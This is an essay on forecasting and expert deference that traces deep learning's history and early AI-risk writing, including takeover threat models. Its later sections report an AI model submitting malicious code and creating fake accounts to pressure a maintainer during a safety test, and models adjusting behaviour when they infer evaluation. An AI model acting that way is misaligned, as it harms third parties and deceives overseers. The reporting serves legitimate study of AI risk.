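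In his reply, *Rock is Strong*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the futurist would not come out ahead if anyone kept score, because his scores would collapse as soon as one of the changes he had dismissed took place. This is true of the logarithmic score, but the Brier score barely penalises someone who says 0% every time. Mowshowitz also doubted that "nothing ever changes" is an easy rule to follow. A forecaster can't use it to work out how likely it is that at least one country of five million people will become a dictatorship within ten years.

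His other main objection is that warnings can do more harm than good. He estimated that Alexander's doctor would see 160,000 patients in her career and miss three cancers, one of which nobody could have treated. Testing everyone to catch the other two would have caused many false positives and unnecessary treatments. Likewise, if a hurricane follows only 2% of other forecasters' warnings, a port may do better to ignore them and let the ships sail, but at 20% it might not. He added that the calculation is very different if the disaster would kill everyone. This is the cost rule again, and Alexander could accept it, because he was complaining about experts who can no longer tell 2% from 20%.

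Mowshowitz blamed the queen more than the volcanologists, because she rewarded them for reassuring her. He suggested that she work out how often alarms should occur, become suspicious if too long passes without one, and reward warnings that were justified at the time even if no eruption followed. He also thought that a listener who knows how good the simple rule is should barely react when experts repeat it.

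Alexander's story isn't a serious objection to trusting Tetlock's foxes, because they didn't earn their reputation by always predicting that nothing would happen. They beat hedgehogs on discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, and a rock can't do that. The danger of trusting a rock is greater for a listener who picks advisers by their record over a few quiet years, when a careful fox and a rock look alike.

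Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* describes a real version of the rock, a program called Nothing Ever Happens that began trading in April 2026. The artist Sterling Crispin released the program, which bets against events on the prediction market Polymarket. About 73.3% of Polymarket's questions end in "No", but if a "No" contract that pays $1 costs 75 cents, always buying it loses almost 2 cents per contract on average. Being right most of the time doesn't make a gambler money when the price already includes the base rate. For the same reason, an adviser who only repeats the base rate doesn't help a listener who already knows it.

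### Discounting a correct warning without wasting it

A listener can be perfectly calibrated and still waste information. The listener who ignores hedgehogs gives some changes a 1.6% chance, and about 1.6% of them happen. But he gives that same forecast to 155 changes with a 6.2% chance and 831 with a 0.8% chance.

A standard way of splitting up the Brier score shows the loss. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) describes the three parts: uncertainty, which depends only on how common the event is; reliability, which penalizes poor calibration; and resolution, which rewards discrimination. The score is uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution.

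A forecaster who always gives the base rate has no resolution but can still be hard to beat. On about 1,500 Polymarket questions, Li and colleagues found that a constant forecast equal to the share of "Yes" outcomes scored 0.216. Four Claude language models from 2025, given only the text of each question, did modestly better, at 0.183 to 0.192.

In the invented example, everyone who uses the advisers' likelihood ratios correctly is perfectly calibrated, so they differ only in resolution. A listener who hears only the fox has a resolution of about 0.0010, and one who hears both advisers has about 0.0020. Ignoring the hedgehog therefore loses about half of the available information, even though more than nine in ten of his warnings are wrong.

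Premise 3 is therefore true of a rule that ignores hedgehogs, but not of every rule that trusts foxes more. A listener who gives a fox's warning a ratio of 20 and a hedgehog's a ratio of 4 favours foxes by the right amount in this example. That listener will still assign a probability of only 6.2% to each of the nine or ten changes that a hedgehog correctly foresaw, because about 145 other hedgehog warnings looked just the same and were wrong. To do better, the listener would need a way to tell the correct warnings from the wrong ones beforehand, such as judging the quality of the hedgehogs' reasons.

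## The early advocates of deep learning

Defenders of hedgehogs often point to a few researchers who kept working on neural networks after most of their colleagues had given up. The best known are Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Their approach, deep learning, took over image recognition after 2012 and then most of artificial intelligence (AI). They were right about an unpopular idea, but it is less obvious that they forecast the change or thought like Tetlock's hedgehogs.

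### Why most researchers gave up

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes on a signal based on the total. A training procedure feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights until most of its answers are right, without anyone writing rules for the task. In the rival approach, symbolic AI, programmers wrote down facts and rules for a computer to reason with.

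The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented an early neural network, the perceptron, to the press in 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) reports that in 97 of 100 trials, the perceptron correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right. It would have failed to tell squares from triangles of about the same size placed at random. Rosenblatt nevertheless told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech was only one difficult step further. Neural networks now do both, but they took about half a century longer than his remarks suggested.

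In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what networks with a single layer of adjustable weights can't do. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and responds whenever *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*. No choice of weights and threshold makes it respond only when exactly one input is 1. To respond to either input alone, *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*. To ignore two zeros, *t* must be at least 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also responds when both inputs are 1.

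Neural-network researchers knew that a second layer of units solves this problem, but they had no good way to train a network with one. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about such networks too, though this was only an intuitive judgement. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the perceptron's potential was "still mostly unexplored", but most AI researchers took the book to show that the whole approach was useless.

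According to Olazaran, many neural network researchers had already left the field. The group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966 when its money ran out, and Rosenblatt couldn't get funding for a large machine. Papert later admitted that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, partly because he thought neural networks were wasting research money. Counting expert opinions in 1970 would therefore have revealed little about whether neural networks could work, because many experts were relying on that book and few people still had the funding to challenge it.

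Olazaran goes further and argues that technical superiority results from winning such a controversy, so it can't explain the win. His interviews suggest that the doubts also had technical grounds. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the US Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that a bigger machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time.

Interest returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that *backpropagation* could train networks with several layers. The method calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Paul Werbos had developed a similar method in the 1970s, but his colleagues resisted it.

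The second wave of enthusiasm faded too. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) recall in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that backpropagation "did not live up to the very high expectations of its advocates". Networks with many layers, which should have given the most impressive results, were very hard to train, and many researchers decided that the problem was too difficult. Even around 2012, the leading computer-vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so, in the reviewers' view, offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

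### What the advocates said before 2012

The advocates' technical writing made bold claims in restrained language. In a 1986 chapter that Olazaran quotes, Rumelhart, Hinton and two colleagues wrote that symbolic descriptions of thought approximate what a network does, and that the approximation is useful in many cases but wrong in some. Bengio and LeCun argued in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (2007) that the popular learning methods of the day had fundamental limits and that deep networks were a more promising way to learn complicated tasks. Neither work included a probability that neural networks would win or a prediction of when they would.

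These authors were arguing for a research programme. Their careers show commitment, but not how likely they thought success was. A researcher could reasonably have spent twenty years on neural networks while giving them a one-in-five chance of working, just as the oil prospector drills a promising site that will probably be dry.

In 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, a colleague of LeCun's at Bell Labs and a pioneer of a rival method, bet a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those of 1995. Larry Jackel, who led their department, bet that by 2000 people would understand quantitatively why large networks worked as well as they did. LeCun signed as the witness, and both men lost.

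Krizhevsky and colleagues have since stated the advocates' idea as a testable claim that, with enough computation and data, learning beats programming on complicated tasks. This is a conditional forecast, the kind Cochrane thought hedgehogs were good at. If the advocates had put it this way in 1986, their success would be good evidence for his view. But Krizhevsky and colleagues write in the same passage that the advocates worked out what had gone wrong only twenty years later. In the 1980s the advocates had expected far more from their small datasets and slow computers than they got, so their record includes a failed forecast as well as a successful one.

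### Foxes in the debate

Olazaran's account of the late 1980s is useful because he finished it in 1991, long before anyone knew who would win. He found three positions. In one, radical supporters such as Hinton thought that neural networks would eventually explain most thinking, including step-by-step reasoning.

The critics were at least as sure of themselves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn wrote that the matter had been "substantially put to rest about thirty years ago". Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher, joked that every twenty years a virus infected brain scientists with uncritical enthusiasm for an idea: Gestalt psychology in the 1920s, cybernetics in the 1940s, perceptrons in the 1960s and now neural networks. Poggio was arguing from base rates, and for the next two decades his argument looked sound.

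The moderates wanted both methods. The philosopher Andy Clark thought that neural networks were better at recognising patterns, and that symbolic models gave the true account of some slow, deliberate reasoning. This was the most fox-like position, and it would have helped a listener anticipate neural networks' success in 2012 at recognising objects in photographs, since that is pattern recognition. A forecaster could expect that success without being a hedgehog. The radicals' more distinctive claim was that networks would also learn to reason.

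### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled photographs. From 2010, researchers competed each year to write programs that sorted a subset into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million photographs for training. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, then at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The winning errors in the two previous years had been about 28% and 26%, so extending that trend would have given about 24%. The much larger drop was a small-scale regime change in the sense used here.

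The method was recognisably the one used in the 1980s, but with far more data and computation. Their network had eight layers with adjustable weights and 60 million parameters, and it trained for five to six days on two graphics chips made for video games. Removing any one of five layers made the results worse, although none of them held more than 1% of the parameters. This was direct evidence that depth mattered, as the advocates had argued.

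Computer vision changed quickly, and by 2015 the winning error rate in the ImageNet competition was below 4%. Neural networks had also become the dominant approach in speech recognition. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

A forecasting tournament would still have favoured the sceptics. Suppose someone had asked every year from 1990 to 2012 whether neural networks would take over image recognition that year. An enthusiast who always said 30% would have had a Brier score of 0.107, and a sceptic who always said 3% would have had 0.042, where lower is better. The sceptic would also have won on the logarithmic score. Those scores are fair for anyone who needed to know what would happen within the year, but someone deciding which research to fund needed to know whether the method could work at all if computers became thousands of times faster.

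### The claim that scale would be enough

The claim that neural networks would gain general abilities just by getting bigger is much stronger than anything ImageNet tested. The 2012 paper contained a modest version of it, in which the researchers expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs [graphics chips] and bigger datasets to become available." In a 2014 talk presenting a translation system, Ilya Sutskever said that a very big network trained on a large dataset was guaranteed to succeed, but he was not predicting human-level AI.

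Two essays later made the general case. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that large language models, which learn by predicting text, would keep gaining abilities as they grew. Both essays mainly addressed the direction of progress rather than its timing.

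Others did give dates. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated in 1998 that cheap computers would match the processing power of the human brain in the 2020s, and expected software to keep pace. Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in 2011 that his probability distribution for the arrival of roughly human-level AI peaked at 2025 and had a mean of 2028. His view has changed little since. Digg reported in November 2026 that he provisionally gave a 65% chance that "Minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, would arrive before 2028.

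Legg's 2011 forecast comes closest in this history to the kind of contrarian prediction that defenders of hedgehogs have in mind. Few researchers then expected human-level AI so soon, and he reasoned largely from the growth of computing power. But he gave his forecast as a probability distribution, so anyone who identified hedgehogs by their certainty would have taken him for a fox.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. The idea already had a large following by then. His shorter-range forecasts have tended to be too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks his prediction that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 as missed. But such misses may be small. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated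 it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that what company leaders expected in six months was likely to happen in six to 18.

The radicals of the 1980s have been more accurate about reasoning than the moderates. In 2025 a neural network from Google DeepMind scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and AI has gone well beyond that since. Clark had preferred symbolic models for slow, deductive work of the kind mathematics requires.

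Whether *scale alone* achieved this depends on what counts as scale. Todd lists four drivers of recent progress: training on more text, learning by trial and error, letting models reason for longer before they answer, and building software around them so they can act as agents. Anyone who expected training the same way on more text to be enough was wrong. Sutton's broader claim fits better, because the first three drivers are general methods that turn more computation into better answers.

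### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made his most famous forecast with a deadline after his success. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. The New Republic also quotes his qualification, "It might be 10 years". Bengio and Sutton were on stage with him. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls extraordinary confidence and no pushback, and The Decoder notes that Sutton nods in the video.

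Hinton's remark was both a forecast of what AI would be able to do and advice about a profession. The forecast was wrong after five years but much closer to right after ten. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. Hospitals use it widely as an aid. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) describes systems that detect abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans up the queue. Some also draft a first interpretation. She warns that doctors can't safely hand over a task unless they understand it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

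The advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is still a shortage. There were 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, and the average salary reached $571,000 in 2025.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. An older population also needs more scans. None of this can be inferred from how well a neural network classifies images, so Hinton's main idea was little help with most of what determined the outcome.

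If medical schools and hospitals had followed his advice, the shortage would be much worse. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so new ones would have stopped entering the workforce around 2021. If 3% of the workforce had retired each year after that, it would have shrunk by about 14% by now. The false alarm did some harm even though hospitals ignored it. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

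In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he also said that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's hedgehogs often made the same defence. It is more justified in Hinton's case than in most, since the technology did improve roughly as he said, but a hospital deciding how many doctors to train needs to know the timing too.

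### One idea, many methods

Nobody has published scores for Hinton, LeCun or Bengio on Tetlock's questionnaire, so calling them hedgehogs is a judgement based on their public record. They fit the first of the three traits well, because each built a career on the idea that machines should learn from examples through layers of simple units.

They fit the second, resistance to contrary evidence, less well. They kept the main idea through decades of disappointing results, but they changed their methods often and borrowed widely. Olazaran describes how Hinton and his colleagues took the concepts of energy and temperature from statistical physics to train one kind of network in the early 1980s. They then turned to backpropagation, which worked better. The 2012 network used a new type of unit that sped up training and a new technique to stop it from memorising its examples.

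Hinton's "completely obvious" is a clear example of an extreme probability, and the technical papers contain nothing like it. He could sound like a fox when writing for specialists and like a hedgehog on stage, so someone who used style to decide how much to trust him would have reached different conclusions from the papers than from the stage remarks.

His record also suggests taking such a person's main idea seriously while discounting his predicted dates and his certainty. The idea that learning beats programming was very valuable, and someone who treated his advice this way would have done well in both 2012 and 2016.

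### Equally committed to other ideas

Other AI researchers were just as devoted to ideas that didn't work out. Many of them believed in symbolic AI, and in its best years they had more money and prestige than the neural-network researchers.

| Advocate | Main idea | Hope | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Thinking is the manipulation of symbols | Machines that can do any human work within 20 years | Nothing close by 1985 |
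| Kazuhiro Fuchi, 1982 | Logic programs on parallel computers | Machines that reason and converse in about ten years | Japan's Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without them |
| Douglas Lenat, 1984 | Common sense, written down by hand | A program, Cyc, that would know enough in about ten years to learn the rest by reading | Cyc never got there, even with millions of rules |

Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, did better for a while. One saved the Digital Equipment Corporation millions of dollars a year by working out which parts customers' computers needed. But the rules were expensive to maintain, the programs failed on cases nobody had anticipated, and the market collapsed in the late 1980s. Edward Feigenbaum, their leading advocate, was right that specialist knowledge was valuable, but collecting it by hand did not lead to the much more general intelligence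 he expected.

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. That famous prediction failed, but Olazaran notes that Minsky denied making it, so it shouldn't count against him.

The people in the table are famous cases, not a random sample, so they can't show what share of committed researchers turn out to be wrong. They do show that commitment alone is poor evidence that a researcher is right. If every serious approach to AI attracts some people who will give their careers to it, the winning and losing approaches will all have had such people, and commitment has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The neural-network researchers seem special partly because of survivorship bias. Lenat worked on Cyc for nearly forty years, but few people tell his story as a lesson in persistence.

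Even researchers who took up neural networks early often dropped them or worked in a different branch of the field from the one that produced the winning network in 2012. Minsky and Papert thought that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with Rosenblatt's ideas in the 1960s, and most of them moved on. Olazaran names several researchers who carried on through the lean 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen. They were at least as early and as stubborn as Hinton, but they mostly worked on networks that learn without labelled examples or that store memories.

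## The early writers on AI risk

Defenders of hedgehogs also point to a few writers who warned that people might lose control of a powerful AI, decades before anyone had built one. As late as 2006 one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, could find no major work on the subject to cite. By 2026 Geoffrey Hinton was giving much the same warning. But the warning combined several claims, and the early writers were right about some and badly wrong about others.

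### From Wiener to Bostrom

By 1960 a checkers program could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) concluded that machines can go beyond what people put into them. He warned that a machine may act too fast for anyone to understand what it is doing in time to stop it, and that it may pursue the goal its makers specified rather than the one they meant. He wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". For example, a computer that learned to fight from a war game could win on points at the cost of national survival if the game's rules didn't match what the country wanted.

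In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still wanted someone to build it. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, he wrote that human survival depends on building one early.

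Yudkowsky, who has no academic training in the field, started out closer to Good than to Wiener. He helped found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build a superintelligence before other technologies could destroy humanity. He then decided that making one safe was the harder and more important problem. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and others, starts from Good's intelligence explosion but treats it as a possible catastrophe. Yudkowsky (2006) argued in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* that two AI designs might differ more than a person differs from a petunia, so nobody should assume that an AI will share human motives.

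In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) mostly discussed when superintelligence might arrive. He considered it contentious whether anyone could guarantee that a superintelligence would obey people, and he thought developers might go ahead without a guarantee because of the economic and military rewards. Bostrom (2009) later listed superintelligent machines, engineered viruses and weapons made with nanotechnology among the threats to human survival this century.

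### Whether it would come, and when

The claim that very capable AI would arrive this century has largely come true. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic produced in about a month. But AI is not yet superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, which means much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, including wisdom and social skills.

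The dates have a worse record.

| Writer | Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" in the twentieth century | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A case for superintelligence by 2033 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI beyond human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Missed |
| Bostrom, 2008 | Less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033 | Open |

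Of the three, only Bostrom showed in detail how he reached his dates. He multiplied the brain's 100 billion neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Another estimate, based on the retina, gave 10¹⁴. If computers kept improving at their usual rate, the fastest would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure by 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the higher one in 2018.

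His forecast about software was much less successful. He made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's methods of learning well enough for programmers to copy them. He was right only about the quantity with a long, steady trend, as a forecaster who trusts base rates would expect.

### How people would build it

None of these writers correctly predicted the technical route. Good believed that designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Bostrom agreed, and doubted that backpropagation would work for large neural networks. But he was right to expect machines to learn from experience, and he dismissed Lenat's Cyc as unpromising. Good was also right that the machine would need to do an enormous number of calculations in parallel.

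Yudkowsky was further off. In his 2006 draft, he compared expecting intelligence from neural networks trained by backpropagation to alchemy. The two groups that defenders of hedgehogs cite most often therefore contradicted each other. A listener in 2006 who trusted bold people with one big idea would have heard from Hinton that neural networks were the way forward and from Yudkowsky that this hope was wishful thinking. Hinton, in turn, missed the danger. He admitted, as Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'*, that for most of his career he and his colleagues assumed networks smarter than people would be a good thing.

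Yet the same chapter contains one of Yudkowsky's best predictions. He warned that researchers might produce AI by accumulating methods that worked, without deeply understanding the whole system, and still feel sure that it would be friendly. The part about building AI without deep understanding describes modern AI fairly well. Wiener had also foreseen that designers would lose track of how a learning machine reached its conclusions.

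### How abruptly

Good's argument leaves open whether an intelligence explosion would take days or decades. Hanson, the economist from the Cato exchange on Tetlock, debated this online with Yudkowsky in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be very fast. In his typical scenario, a small team in a basement would find a few deep insights and write an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Hanson gave more importance to computing power and accumulated content.

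AI has developed more as Hanson expected in this respect. It took vast amounts of computing and data, and hundreds of millions of people were using it long before it could rival the best researchers. The scenario of a basement team with a modest computer has not happened so far. But a sudden jump could still come later, once AI does most AI research.

There is some evidence that Good's feedback loop has started. METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

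Even if AI doubles the speed of research, whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much more work each new generation of AI requires. Suppose each generation makes research twice as fast, and the current one took 12 months to develop. If each new generation requires 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and 6.75 months, and any number of generations would fit into four years. If each requires three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and 27 months, and progress slows down. Yudkowsky (2013) himself treated the returns to reinvesting intelligence as open questions in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

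### Whether it would act against its makers' wishes

Events have confirmed Wiener's basic worry, but not yet its strongest versions. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* describes an experiment in which the researcher Owain Evans and his team gave language models some narrow extra training, and the models began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice.

A more serious case came in July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that nobody was harmed. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often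 answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is close to Wiener's example of a machine that wins the game but sacrifices what its makers care about. It is weaker evidence for the claim that AI systems will develop lasting goals of their own and seek power to achieve them. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, and newer Claude models attacked less often. However, their output also more often included statements that they were in a test, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that systems already adjust their behaviour to what they infer the evaluator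 is looking for.

### Whether it would end in catastrophe

Events have not tested the final claim, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about machines much more capable than today's. If current systems are too weak to overpower humanity, people would have survived until now whether the warning was right or wrong, so their survival is little evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Good's claim that survival depended on building such a machine early looks somewhat worse, since humanity has survived without one for sixty years.

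The early writers could be right about catastrophe even though they were wrong about how AI would be built, since a neural network could be as dangerous as anything a programmer wrote by hand. How suddenly AI advances matters more, because developers have time to notice and fix problems when progress is slow, but no chance to correct a mistake if one system leaps ahead of everyone overnight. Gradual progress so far should therefore have lowered the risk estimates of people who relied on a sudden leap, unless they found other reasons for worry.

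### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and some readers believed it largely because he did. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's probabilities no more weight than those of anyone else who was smart and had thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage. He had already examined the older arguments for AI risk in a long interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

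His two clearest examples came from Yudkowsky's youth. In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI beyond human level, probably by about 2010, and the institute worked on a new programming language for the purpose.

Three more examples were disputed. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been far too sure of the basement scenario, had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite large gaps, and had relied too much on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about AI behaviour from theorems about rational choice. His sixth complaint was that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

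Garfinkel put his list under the heading "cherry-picked examples", and wrote that a fuller survey would surely give a better impression of Yudkowsky. He also gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. Because the examples were cherry-picked, the list can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. Choosing only someone's misses is as misleading as choosing only Roubini's hits. The list is better evidence that Yudkowsky tends to predict dramatic change soon, because the clear misses all erred in that direction, as the forecasts of Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

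One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had long since disowned everything he wrote before about 2002 and had called the 2001 date "only a guess". The commenter also saw no sense in demanding that Yudkowsky admit a mistake on the disputed examples, since both of them still thought he was right. As another commenter replied, disowning a failed forecast doesn't remove it from someone's record. But it does matter whether they learned from it.

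The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a more fundamental objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but thought that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and that cautious people look better because they never make large claims. He thought the point of deferring to someone like Yudkowsky is to learn which ideas to take seriously. He proposed correcting for the overconfidence and then giving the corrected view substantial weight. For example, if Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind a research project and everyone else gives them a 10% chance, halving his figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight produces an estimate of 20.5%. That is about twice the 10% a funder would use if they ignored him.

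Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that some decisions depend heavily on the probability. Work to prevent engineered pandemics has little long-term value if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. If the chance of AI catastrophe is 99.99%, the work matters in only one of every 10,000 futures, but if the chance is 50%, it matters in half of them. Even if Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, as Ngo guessed, someone whose estimate was 50% would value the work ten times as much as he would.

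Ngo's proposal is useful for deciding what to investigate, because a neglected idea can deserve attention whether its probability is 20% or 90%. It is less useful for dividing a fixed budget between AI and pandemics, which requires knowing how far to correct the probability. In his reply to Ngo, Garfinkel similarly distinguished between being unusually innovative and giving unusually reliable probabilities.

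After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not properly supported his main conclusion, because he had listed reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's estimates without weighing them against reasons to trust them, such as the years Yudkowsky had spent on the problem. He also wished he had explained how he chose the examples, and thought he might drop the one about coherence arguments. But he still thought Yudkowsky had a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, since they may have been early because they are too easily convinced. The same reason for doubt applies to people who correctly predict a rare event in Denrell and Fang's model.

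### Were they hedgehogs?

Yudkowsky comes closest to being a hedgehog. He explains most of what he expects from AI with one idea, the power of intelligence, and by 2022 he was close to certain. He doesn't fit perfectly, though, because he reversed his early view that people should build superintelligence as fast as possible.

The others sound much more like foxes. Wiener refused to predict when computers would master chess because he wasn't an expert on the game. Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability to leave room for new evidence, according to Gizmodo. Bostrom calculated ranges, labelled his guesses as guesses and added four postscripts to his 1998 paper as news came in. In the last, he said that he had outlined a case *for* superintelligence by 2033, that one could also make a case against it, and that he put the chance below 50%.

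The history is therefore weak evidence for premise 2, that hedgehogs are over-represented among those who foresee regime changes. Only one of the four well-known writers is clearly a hedgehog, which is too few to show any pattern, and the four are famous partly because AI later became powerful.

It also weakens premise 3, that a rule favouring foxes gives too little weight to the people who foresee such changes. A listener who followed the rule in 2008 could have read the postscript in which Bostrom advised taking seriously the possibility of superintelligence by 2033. That was enough to justify some research on controlling it. The rule would rightly have led the listener to discount Yudkowsky's dates and his basement scenario. The listener might also have missed some of Yudkowsky's arguments, and Ngo thinks people underestimate how hard those were to invent.

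### A warning from a fox

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He long expected AI to improve fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He and Yudkowsky disagreed about the pace of improvement and made a bet on it. In 2022 he took a fox's approach to one of Yudkowsky's bleakest essays, listing the points on which he agreed and disagreed.

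On 9 November 2026, Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto by saying he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would make the decisions on Earth, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Christiano hoped that governments would slow development down.

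A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years. The coin flip is higher but compatible with these figures, because it assumes full speed and Christiano expects much of the risk to come after the first year.

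His reasons differ from Yudkowsky's in 2008. He worries that large companies will soon use AI to improve AI so quickly that they lose control of it. He also worries that slowing down at that point would be hard, because their security is too weak to stop someone stealing the models or the methods behind them. This argument doesn't depend on a team in a basement having a secret insight. The case for AI risk needed a new argument of this kind once the original version of a sudden leap had failed.

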